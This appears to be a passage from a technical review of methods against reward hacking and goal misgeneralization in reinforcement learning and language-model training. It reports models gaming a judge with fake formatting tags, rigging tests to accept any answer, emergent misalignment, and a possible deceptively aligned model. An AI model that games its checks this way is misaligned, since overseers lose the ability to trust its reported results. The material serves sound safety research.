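1. Penalizing the gradient leads training to a flat maximum of the proxy reward, where small changes to the weights hardly reduce it.
2. At a flat maximum, the model rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards.
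3. Similar responses should have similar true rewards, so a large difference in proxy reward between them must be an error. A model that produces fewer such pairs therefore avoids these errors.

For example, suppose the proxy gives two similar responses rewards that differ by 3, while their true rewards differ by at most 0.5. Under the standard model of human preferences, the proxy predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring response at least 95% of the time, but the true figure is at most 62%. If 10% of the model's pairs are like this, the proxy's average prediction loss is at least 0.02 higher than that of a perfect reward.

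The proof assumes that responses are continuous quantities with normally distributed variation, whereas language models choose among separate tokens. It also assumes that the proxy reward is smooth and that the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses. The assumption about the true reward is doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring similarity by meaning, but acknowledge the objection. The last step shows that a reward is inaccurate if it differs greatly between similar responses, but a reward without such differences may still be inaccurate.

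### Resetting the reference model

Ackermann and colleagues first tested their idea indirectly, through reference resets, which use an ordinary KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current one. In theory, training to the optimum k times this way gives the same policy as training once with a penalty k times weaker. In the earlier example, where the reference model hacks 1% of the time, ten rounds at β = 1 should raise the hack's share to 99.6%, the same as one round at β = 0.1. Any protection must therefore come from the path that training takes.

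The experiments used a large reward model as the source of true preferences about summaries. After each reset, the gradient rose sharply and then shrank once the reward had leveled off. As it shrank, the solution became flatter and the smaller training reward model became more accurate on the current responses. Longer rounds generally worked better. This result runs against early stopping, because the benefit came from continuing after the reward had stopped improving.

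With resets, the large reward model preferred a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's summaries to reference summaries 78.1% of the time, up from 62.2% without them. Resets also helped a larger Pythia model and a small Qwen model, but not a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them. On the smaller Pythia model, no fixed KL penalty did as well as resets, nor did one that weakened over time. This counts against the idea that resets work just by loosening the penalty, but it doesn't prove that flatness caused the improvement, since a reset also keeps the model near the responses it has most recently learned.

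### Results with an explicit gradient penalty

To penalize the gradient directly, the researchers compute it, shift the weights slightly in its direction and compute it again. The difference between the two results shows how quickly the gradient is changing. They reuse the same responses for both calculations, which avoids most of the extra computation. In one experiment on eight processors, updating the model took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step took only about 1% longer.

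The clearest test of reward hacking used grade-school math problems. In one version, a program checked the answers, and in the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judged them with access to the correct answer. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. The table shows true accuracy on new problems.

| Regularizer | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
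|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a regularizer, the smaller model learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. The judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy fell. The gradient grew as the hacking began, which suggests that designers could use this growth as a warning sign when they can't measure the true reward.

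The comparison with the KL penalty is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers did not tune the strength of either penalty for these problems, so a different KL penalty might have done better. They used three seeds for the smaller model but do not report how much results varied between runs for the larger one.

In an experiment on following instructions, they did tune both penalties, and they stopped every run early. For a 3-billion-parameter model, GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the trained model's response to a reference response 44.2% of the time with early stopping alone, 52.8% with a KL penalty added and 59.2% with a gradient penalty added instead. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model, early stopping alone brought no improvement, while adding the gradient penalty raised the figure from 12.8% to 18.5%. GPT-4.1-Nano also supplied the training preferences, so this experiment would not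 reveal whether the models had learned to exploit flaws in its judgment.

The gradient penalty also reduced a milder problem, in which the model neglected hard questions. On a more difficult set of math problems, an unregularized model's accuracy in the hardest categories rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With the gradient penalty, accuracy reached 16.2%.

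Ackermann and colleagues warn that a proxy reward might have maxima that are flat but wrong. Suppose a judge gives full marks to any answer written in a confident tone. A model could then change its wording freely without losing reward, and the gradient penalty might lead it toward confident wrong answers. The gradient would stay small, so a designer monitoring it would get no warning. The researchers did not see this in their experiments.

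### Less reward hacking and a changed objective

If an objective is whatever a network reliably steers toward, the gradient penalty changed the models' objective in the experiments with a judge, because pleasing the judge and solving the problem required different responses and the penalized models solved more problems. But a model may avoid an exploit only because it never discovered it. It might start using the formatting trick if someone showed it the trick or continued training it without the penalty. The researchers tested neither possibility. Such tests matter because the early-stopped Qwen3-235B seemed aligned until adversarial prompts made it behave like the fully trained model.

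These experiments also involve a faulty reward, where the exploit may be sharper than the intended solution. In goal misgeneralization, the intended and unintended solutions differ less in sharpness, so the penalty is less able to separate them. In the two-weight model, the squared gradient is 20 times the squared error, whichever weights produced that error. A model that relies on the coin and one that relies on the right end are therefore equally flat, and gradient descent with the penalty still ends at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4.

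## Entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning

An entropy bonus rewards an agent for keeping its choice of actions varied, whereas KL penalties, early stopping and gradient penalties limit what training does to a model. The bonus keeps the agent trying actions it would otherwise give up, and engineers mostly use it to help agents explore.

The entropy of a policy in a given situation is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the action the agent takes. An agent that chooses evenly among four actions has an entropy of 1.39 nats. If it takes one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, its entropy is 0.17 nats. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximizes the expected total, over all steps, of

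reward + α × entropy

where α is the entropy coefficient. When the agent makes only one choice, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the action's reward. If two actions earn 2 and 1, the agent should choose the better one 73% of the time at α = 1 and 99.3% of the time at α = 0.2.

### What exploration can find out

An entropy bonus encourages varied behavior, in the hope that the agent will be less likely to settle on the first proxy that earns reward and may find evidence that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal. Suppose the proxy earns a reward of 0.8 and the intended behavior earns 1, but the agent has never tried the intended behavior and expects no reward from it. With an entropy coefficient of α = 0.2, the best policy under those beliefs still tries the intended behavior 1.8% of the time, so the agent soon discovers that it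 earns more.

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a task where varied behavior seems to have helped an agent avoid a poor solution. The agent had to reach a goal behind a wall, which made it easy to get stuck. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular maximum-entropy algorithm, learned to go around the wall, while PPO, a common algorithm without the maximum-entropy objective, did not.

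Going around the wall earned more reward. In CoinRun's training levels, by contrast, varied actions can move the character but not the coin, so the agent could explore every level and never see a coin away from the right end. If the proxy and the intended goal earn the same reward in every training situation, exploration cannot produce rewards that distinguish them.

Exploration also reduces capability. In CoinRun, a single collision with an obstacle kills the character (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). If random actions added a 1% risk of death at each of 20 obstacles, an otherwise perfect agent would finish only 82% of levels. A maximum-entropy agent can reduce this loss by acting precisely near obstacles and more randomly elsewhere.

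### Many routes to the same goal

An agent can vary its actions a great deal and still pursue only one goal. In a deterministic environment, where an action always has the same result in the same state, the entropies of an agent's successive choices add up, on average, to the entropy of its distribution over trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions). The policy that maximizes expected total reward plus α times this entropy therefore gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(R/α), where R is the trajectory's total reward. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely.

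Suppose an agent can follow 100 trajectories that serve the proxy and 10 that serve the intended goal, and all of them earn the same reward. The best policy follows each one with a probability of 1/110, so it favors the proxy by 10 to 1. To check this, let q be the share of episodes that serve the proxy. The entropy is then

q ln(100/q) + (1 − q) ln(10/(1 − q))

which is highest when q/(1 − q) = 10. The result is the same for every positive α.

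A higher reward for the intended goal can outweigh its smaller number of trajectories, but only if α is low enough. If each intended trajectory earns 1 more than each proxy trajectory, the odds are about 15 to 1 in favor of the intended goal at α = 0.2, but 3.7 to 1 in favor of the proxy at α = 1.

*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same effect with an agent that builds molecules from fragments. If the agent can assemble one molecule in two different orders, it produces that molecule twice as often as the reward alone would warrant. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) points out that the number of paths typically grows exponentially with their length, so the agent can reach outcomes that take longer far more often than their reward warrants. This could favor a proxy that leaves the agent plenty of time to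 wander.

Deleu and colleagues prove that designers can remove this bias by correcting the reward. In the simplest version, designers subtract α ln n from the reward for an outcome that the agent can reach in n ways. In the example above, they would subtract α ln 100 from the reward for each proxy trajectory and α ln 10 from the reward for each intended one, which would make the two goals equally likely. But they would already need to know which trajectories served which goal, and in that case they could stop rewarding the proxy instead.

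The counting argument also applies only if the two goals lead to different trajectories in training. In CoinRun, the coin is at the right end of the level during training, so every successful route reaches both, and the entropy bonus favors neither goal.

Some methods reward variety in the states an agent visits instead of in its actions. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) found that agents trained this way explored new levels almost as well as familiar ones in three games related to CoinRun. But an agent could use this skill to pursue either the intended goal or an unintended one.

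### What the robustness theorems cover

Varied behavior can help when something changes after training. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained agents to push a puck to a target, then put an obstacle in the way. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes, some of which still worked.

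They also prove two theorems, with α set to 1, about how well such policies do under the worst change in a limited set:

- **Changes in reward.** If a policy gives every action some probability, its maximum-entropy score equals its worst-case total reward over a particular set of altered reward functions. None of these can lower the reward for any action too far below the original. The set depends on the policy, so the changes may target the states it visits most.
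- **Changes in dynamics**, meaning how actions affect the environment. Here the guarantee applies to the true reward r only if designers train the agent on a more pessimistic one, (ln r)/T plus a term for the randomness of the environment, where T is the number of steps in an episode. The true reward must always be positive. The agent's score then gives a lower bound on its worst-case performance. With a discrete set of actions, the permitted amount of change is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so a larger coefficient protects against larger changes.

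Neither theorem covers moving the coin in CoinRun. Touching the coin still earns the same reward, and each action still has the same effect. Only the starting layout changes, and both theorems assume a fixed distribution of starting states. A designer could describe the new layout as a change in dynamics, but that change would rule out transitions that were common in training, and the second theorem excludes changes that extreme.

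Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the pessimistic reward can be hard to compute and that their limits on change differ from those usually used in robustness research. In one experiment, they moved the puck partway through an episode and compared agents trained with different entropy coefficients. All the agents did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest coefficient coped with bigger disturbances.

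### When the intended behavior requires precision

An entropy bonus can also make an agent prefer a worse outcome because that outcome leaves more actions open. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the possible actions earn 1 and the rest earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. Without an entropy bonus, the agent should go to the good state and choose an action that earns 1.

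With α = 1, the bonus reverses this preference. Careful play in the good state earns 2 more reward than any action in the bad state, but it limits the agent to a tenth of the actions, which lowers its entropy by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The best policy therefore goes to the bad state about 58% of the time. If α were below about 0.87, the best policy would usually go to the good state. In the experiment, SAC learned to aim for the bad state and PPO for the good one.

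Zhang and colleagues also prove that knowing the best policy is not enough to rule out this problem. In any environment with continuous actions, adding certain states can make the maximum-entropy agent behave in any chosen way, including the worst possible way, while leaving the ordinary best policy unchanged. More training or exploration would not help, because the theorem describes the policy that training aims to reach.

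The theorem doesn't show how often such states occur, but Zhang and colleagues found similar problems in realistic simulations. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, but better in three other tasks, including the one with the wall. Because SAC and PPO differ in many ways, the researchers also ran a more convincing test in which they changed only SAC. They made SAC ignore the entropy bonus wherever the bonus substantially changed its estimate of which actions were best. This improved its control of the vehicle and the quadrotor, although the method would be impractical in larger environments.

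These were failures of skill, but the same mechanism could affect which goal an agent learns. If the intended goal requires precise actions and a proxy can be achieved with imprecise ones, the entropy bonus favors the proxy.

### Entropy collapse in language models

For language models, *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines policy entropy as the average entropy of the model's choice of next token. This entropy often collapses during reinforcement learning because training makes successful responses more likely. The model then tries fewer alternatives, so the responses it already favors get even more of the reinforcement. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring.

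*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports this pattern in 11 open models trained without a KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. A simple formula relates performance R to entropy H:

R = −a e^H + b

Since entropy can't fall below zero, performance can't rise above b − a. On this account, a model improves by reducing its entropy and stops improving when entropy reaches zero.

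Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that a model can improve without losing entropy overall. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting level. The bonus grew stronger while entropy stayed low and weaker once entropy recovered. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and ended higher than in a run without the bonus.

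The relation between entropy and performance also varied between tasks. Although the model trained only on mathematics, its coding scores rose as entropy fell, with a correlation of −0.89. Its instruction-following scores tended to fall with entropy, with a correlation of +0.63, and for one year's competition problems the correlation was close to zero. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model for low entropy, without giving it any correct answers. Other methods limit entropy collapse by restraining the updates that cause most of it. According to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the verl training library, one of these methods improved average benchmark results by 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

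Jin and colleagues also compared coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The lower the coefficient, the more overconfident the model became, and the less its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A model's confidence would therefore be a less useful check after its entropy had collapsed. The comparison doesn't show whether the coefficient changed what the model was trying to achieve, since a model can word its answers in many ways while pursuing the same goal.

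### Entropy and reward hacking

The most direct test of entropy bonuses as a defense against reward hacking found little benefit. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models of three sizes to write summaries that a reward model would score highly. They replaced the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus and tried several coefficients. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries.

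At the learning rate where a KL penalty worked well, all the models with an entropy bonus soon learned to exploit the reward model, whatever the coefficient. At a tenth of that rate, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably, but it did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed with every coefficient, even at lower learning rates.

This is probably because an entropy bonus doesn't pull a model back toward sensible text. A model that chose evenly among 50,000 tokens would write gibberish with an entropy of 10.8 nats per token, close to the highest possible. An entropy bonus rewards this, even though it would incur a large KL penalty. In the experiments, the entropy bonus tended to rise in the runs with overoptimization and fall in the stable ones.

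Çağatan and Akgün also trained with an entropy penalty instead of a bonus. This stopped the overoptimization in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. They ran each setting with only one seed and caution that the link between entropy and hacking is a correlation.

A model with low entropy can still cheat, because it may have settled on a single hack. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from examples before reinforcement learning cheated in up to about 96% of its responses, always by making the test accept any answer. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only by reinforcement learning had more varied outputs and reached about 60%, usually by changing the problem to fit its answer. The models differed in size and training, so entropy may not explain why one cheated more often.

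### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary the entropy coefficient and then use a disambiguating test to find out which goal an agent learned. Çağatan and Akgün varied the coefficient, but their reward was faulty, so they measured reward hacking and not goal misgeneralization. Eysenbach and Levine came close by moving a button that a robot had to press. The maximum-entropy robot did better than one trained by a different algorithm, but it had learned many ways to press the button. Its varied movements might explain its success even if it had not learned to pursue the button itself over the button's usual location.

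CoinRun would pose the same difficulty, because an agent trained with a large coefficient would wander more and so bump into more displaced coins by accident. Experimenters could reduce this problem by having each agent always take its most probable action during the test.

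## Changing the training data instead

Regularizers are meant to influence which objective a model learns when the training data fit more than one. Designers can instead add training situations in which the intended objective and the proxy earn different rewards. If the coin is moved during training, for example, an agent that runs past it loses reward whatever its inductive biases are, so designers don't have to work out which goal is simpler, faster to compute or in a flatter region of the loss landscape.

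### A few displaced coins

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents and varied how often the coin was in a random place. Placing it randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. The difference in reward at 2% was small. The coin earns 10 points, so an agent that finished every level but missed every displaced coin would average 9.8 points, compared with 10 for one that always reached the coin.

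Shah and colleagues found that agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level even when training placed the coin at random only within the rightmost 20%. A similar change worked in Monster Gridworld. Agents trained on 100-step episodes instead of 25-step ones experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200 steps.

The training data has to vary in ways that separate the intended objective from others that fit the same data. CoinRun's original training levels all had different obstacles, but the coin was always at the right end, so agents learned to run right rather than to seek the coin.

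The two-weight model shows why a few examples can be enough and why they may work slowly. Suppose that 2% of examples show a coin away from the right end. The average loss is then

0.98(w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)² + 0.02(w₁ − 1)²

which is zero only at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Gradient descent from zero first moves close to the old solution, w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4, and then drifts toward relying only on the coin. The drift is about 300 times slower than the initial movement. If only 0.02% of examples showed a displaced coin, it would be about 31,000 times slower, and designers might well end training before it had much effect.

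### Searching for levels where the agent fails

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* analyzes training in which few levels are separating, meaning that the intended goal and the proxy call for different behavior. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels, but in practice only approximately. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, training gets within 0.02 of the best average, and 1% of levels are separating. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may still produce it. If every level after training is separating, the same agent could score zero.

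The paper proves that this can happen whenever the share of separating levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. The proof shows only that such an agent is possible, and inductive biases still influence whether training produces it.

The proposed remedy uses regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets on a level and the most any policy could get there. In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimize it. In the example, the adversary would pick only separating levels, so an agent that pursued the proxy could lose 1 in reward instead of 0.01. The paper proves that if an agent sees the whole level and gets within 0.02 of the lowest possible worst-case regret, it also gets within 0.02 of the best possible reward on any mix of levels available to the adversary. Designers don't need to know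 the proxy in advance, but they must be able to train on separating levels and reward the agent correctly there.

The researchers tested both approaches in three kinds of maze, varying the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy until that share reached about 10% in two kinds of maze and about 1% in the third. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, so designers can't assume that a share that works in one environment will work in another.

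The regret-based methods stored levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on them. The most advanced version also randomly edited stored levels and calculated the best possible reward exactly. It was highly robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

Other versions fell further short of the theory. The adversary had few chances to find and store separating levels when they were very rare, and when there were none, it could help only if its edits could create them. Most versions also have to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's own best attempt. For example, if an agent has never opened more than one of a level's three chests and still opens one, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is two chests. In a maze with keys and chests, such errors made training with the editing adversary work less well than ordinary training.

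A language model might help designers think of levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) showed GPT-4 Turbo how an agent behaved in mazes with cheese in or near the top-right corner. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that the agent could be confusing the cheese with its location. They then had GPT-4 Turbo compare the agent's routes in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and trained a reward model on its preferences.

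The agent spent the last third of its training in the original mazes with this new reward. It then did better in new mazes for seven of the ten cheese region sizes tested. It did not improve when the cheese had always been in the corner itself, where a reward for reaching the cheese and a reward for reaching the corner are the same. This maze was already a published example of goal misgeneralization, so GPT-4 Turbo may have detected the problem more easily than it would in a new environment.

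### Asking for the unwanted trait

Designers who know the unwanted behavior but have no examples that separate it from the intended behavior can use inoculation prompting. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then leave it out when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math questions with answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals, though less often than a model trained without the instruction.

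Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's default behavior less. Suppose a trait's strength is the model's default tendency plus the effect of the instruction, and training raises the total to 1. Without an instruction, the default has to rise from 0 to 1. If the instruction contributes 0.9, the default rises by at most 0.1, and only that increase remains when designers remove the instruction.

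Two experiments support this explanation. Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same procedure worked less well when the character was Alice and the trait was writing in capital letters. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, found that instructions usually worked better the more strongly they had elicited the trait before training. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases, and in the fifth the original model didn't follow the instructions at all.

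In one experiment, which resembles CoinRun, they trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. The test data reversed this relation. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. The training data contained no exceptions, so the instruction substituted for examples that would have distinguished the shortcut from the intended task. But the designers had to know the shortcut, and instructions that named a different concept worked much worse.

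The wording can also matter. In a test of whether models agree with users' mistakes, an instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct became much less effective when the researchers changed "behave" to "respond". Results also vary between tasks. Tan and colleagues nearly eliminated emergent misalignment on three data sets by telling the model that it was a "malicious, evil assistant", but the reduction was much smaller for legal advice in the comparison of defenses described earlier.

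Inoculation can also keep reward hacking in training from carrying over into use. In *Countdown-Code*, models whose training prompts mentioned the loophole exploited it almost every time, but almost never did so when the researchers removed that text. In one prompt, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) asks the model to hack its reward and explains that this helps developers find flaws in their training environments. The paper also reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not inoculate models against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

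### When good behavior depends on the context

Mixing in good examples may teach a model to behave well only in situations that resemble them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, under 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for each answer as a Python string, which resembled the code data, 25.0% were misaligned. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of the answers requested in this format were still misaligned.

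Further training on good examples did not reliably fix the problem. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations could pass the standard tests but still become misaligned when a prompt resembled the code data. The earlier comparison of defenses, in which mixing in selected conversations did better overall than a KL penalty, may have missed this kind of misalignment.

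Inoculated models had the same weakness. Prompts similar in form to the inoculation instruction could bring out the misalignment, even if they had the opposite meaning. This happened less often when models learned from their own outputs or from answers that included reasoning, but it still happened.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a specially trained label that ordinary text can't reproduce to try to prevent accidental triggering. The label reduced unwanted reward hacking more than other forms of inoculation, although typed descriptions of the hack could still bring it back in some models. The method failed on tasks involving harassment and agreement with wrong answers.

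Examples that separate the objectives would not rule out a deceptively aligned model that recognized them as training, so the outcome would still depend on inductive biases. Minimax regret has the same limit, because the adversary can choose only situations that the designers can build.

### Situations designers can't foresee or judge

Designers may also fail to anticipate a situation that the training data needs to cover. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life. Because she always met her friends in restaurants, it learns to book restaurants rather than arrange whatever she prefers. During the pandemic, it tries to talk her out of a video call. Its designers could have included video calls in the training data, but only if they had realized they needed to.

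Covering every possibility in the training data quickly becomes impractical. If 20 yes-or-no features of the world stay constant in training, 190 pairs of them could change together, and there are over a million possible combinations. A good inductive bias could help with combinations that nobody has listed.

In other cases, designers can build the situation but can't tell which answer is right, so they have to train on questions they can judge and hope the model generalizes well to the rest. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, using reward models based on LLaMA-30B, an early open language model. They trained each model to judge responses to one kind of instruction and tested it on another.

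A model trained on Python problems generalized well to US history, where it judged answers with 84% accuracy. But models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred a disobedient response when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. They seemed to favor responses that resembled internet text over ones that followed the instruction.

The researchers then compared seven fine-tuning methods on the 15 shifts they had selected as most challenging. They restricted changes to the training data, so the comparison mainly tested the methods' inductive biases. Their score was

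(accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy before) / accuracy the model is capable of

where the last term comes mostly from training directly on the new kind of instruction. For example, if fine-tuning raises accuracy from 45% to 60% and the model is capable of 90%, the score is 17%.

LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, scored 4% on average. The best method, mass mean shift, scored 12%. It finds a direction in the model's existing internal activity that distinguishes good responses from bad ones. LoRA generalized worse even though it was more accurate on data like its training data, at 94% compared with 86%. The highest achievable average was about 48%, and even mass mean shift did at most slightly better than chance on 6 of the 15 shifts.

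### Combining data and biases

A favorable bias can reduce the number of separating examples that designers need. Suppose a network's biases put the intended objective 6 units behind the proxy, which makes the odds against it about 400 to 1, and each separating example narrows the gap by 0.5 units. Twelve examples then make the odds even. A regularizer that narrows the initial gap by 4 units reduces the number needed to four, while one that widens it by 4 units raises the number to 20. Strong L2 penalties helped similarly with the CelebA photographs, but only after the researchers had given more weight to the rare groups.

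Designers can also try to train a model to extrapolate from weak to stronger supervision. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels the training data with descriptions of how the responses were evaluated. The hope is that the model will learn how good behavior depends on the quality of the evaluation, so designers can then ask for behavior suited to a stricter evaluation. The evidence so far consists of two small experiments.

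Separating examples are also useful for choosing a regularizer. Clymer and colleagues propose testing methods on distribution shifts where people know the right answers, then using the best ones where people don't. Designers could do some of this testing on smaller models. Across 69 shifts, the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model after LoRA fine-tuning correlated at 0.95 with that of a 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.74 for a 3-billion-parameter model. These models are close in size, however. They could also do well on every task by imitating human judgment, so a method that passes such tests might still fail on questions that people would answer wrongly.
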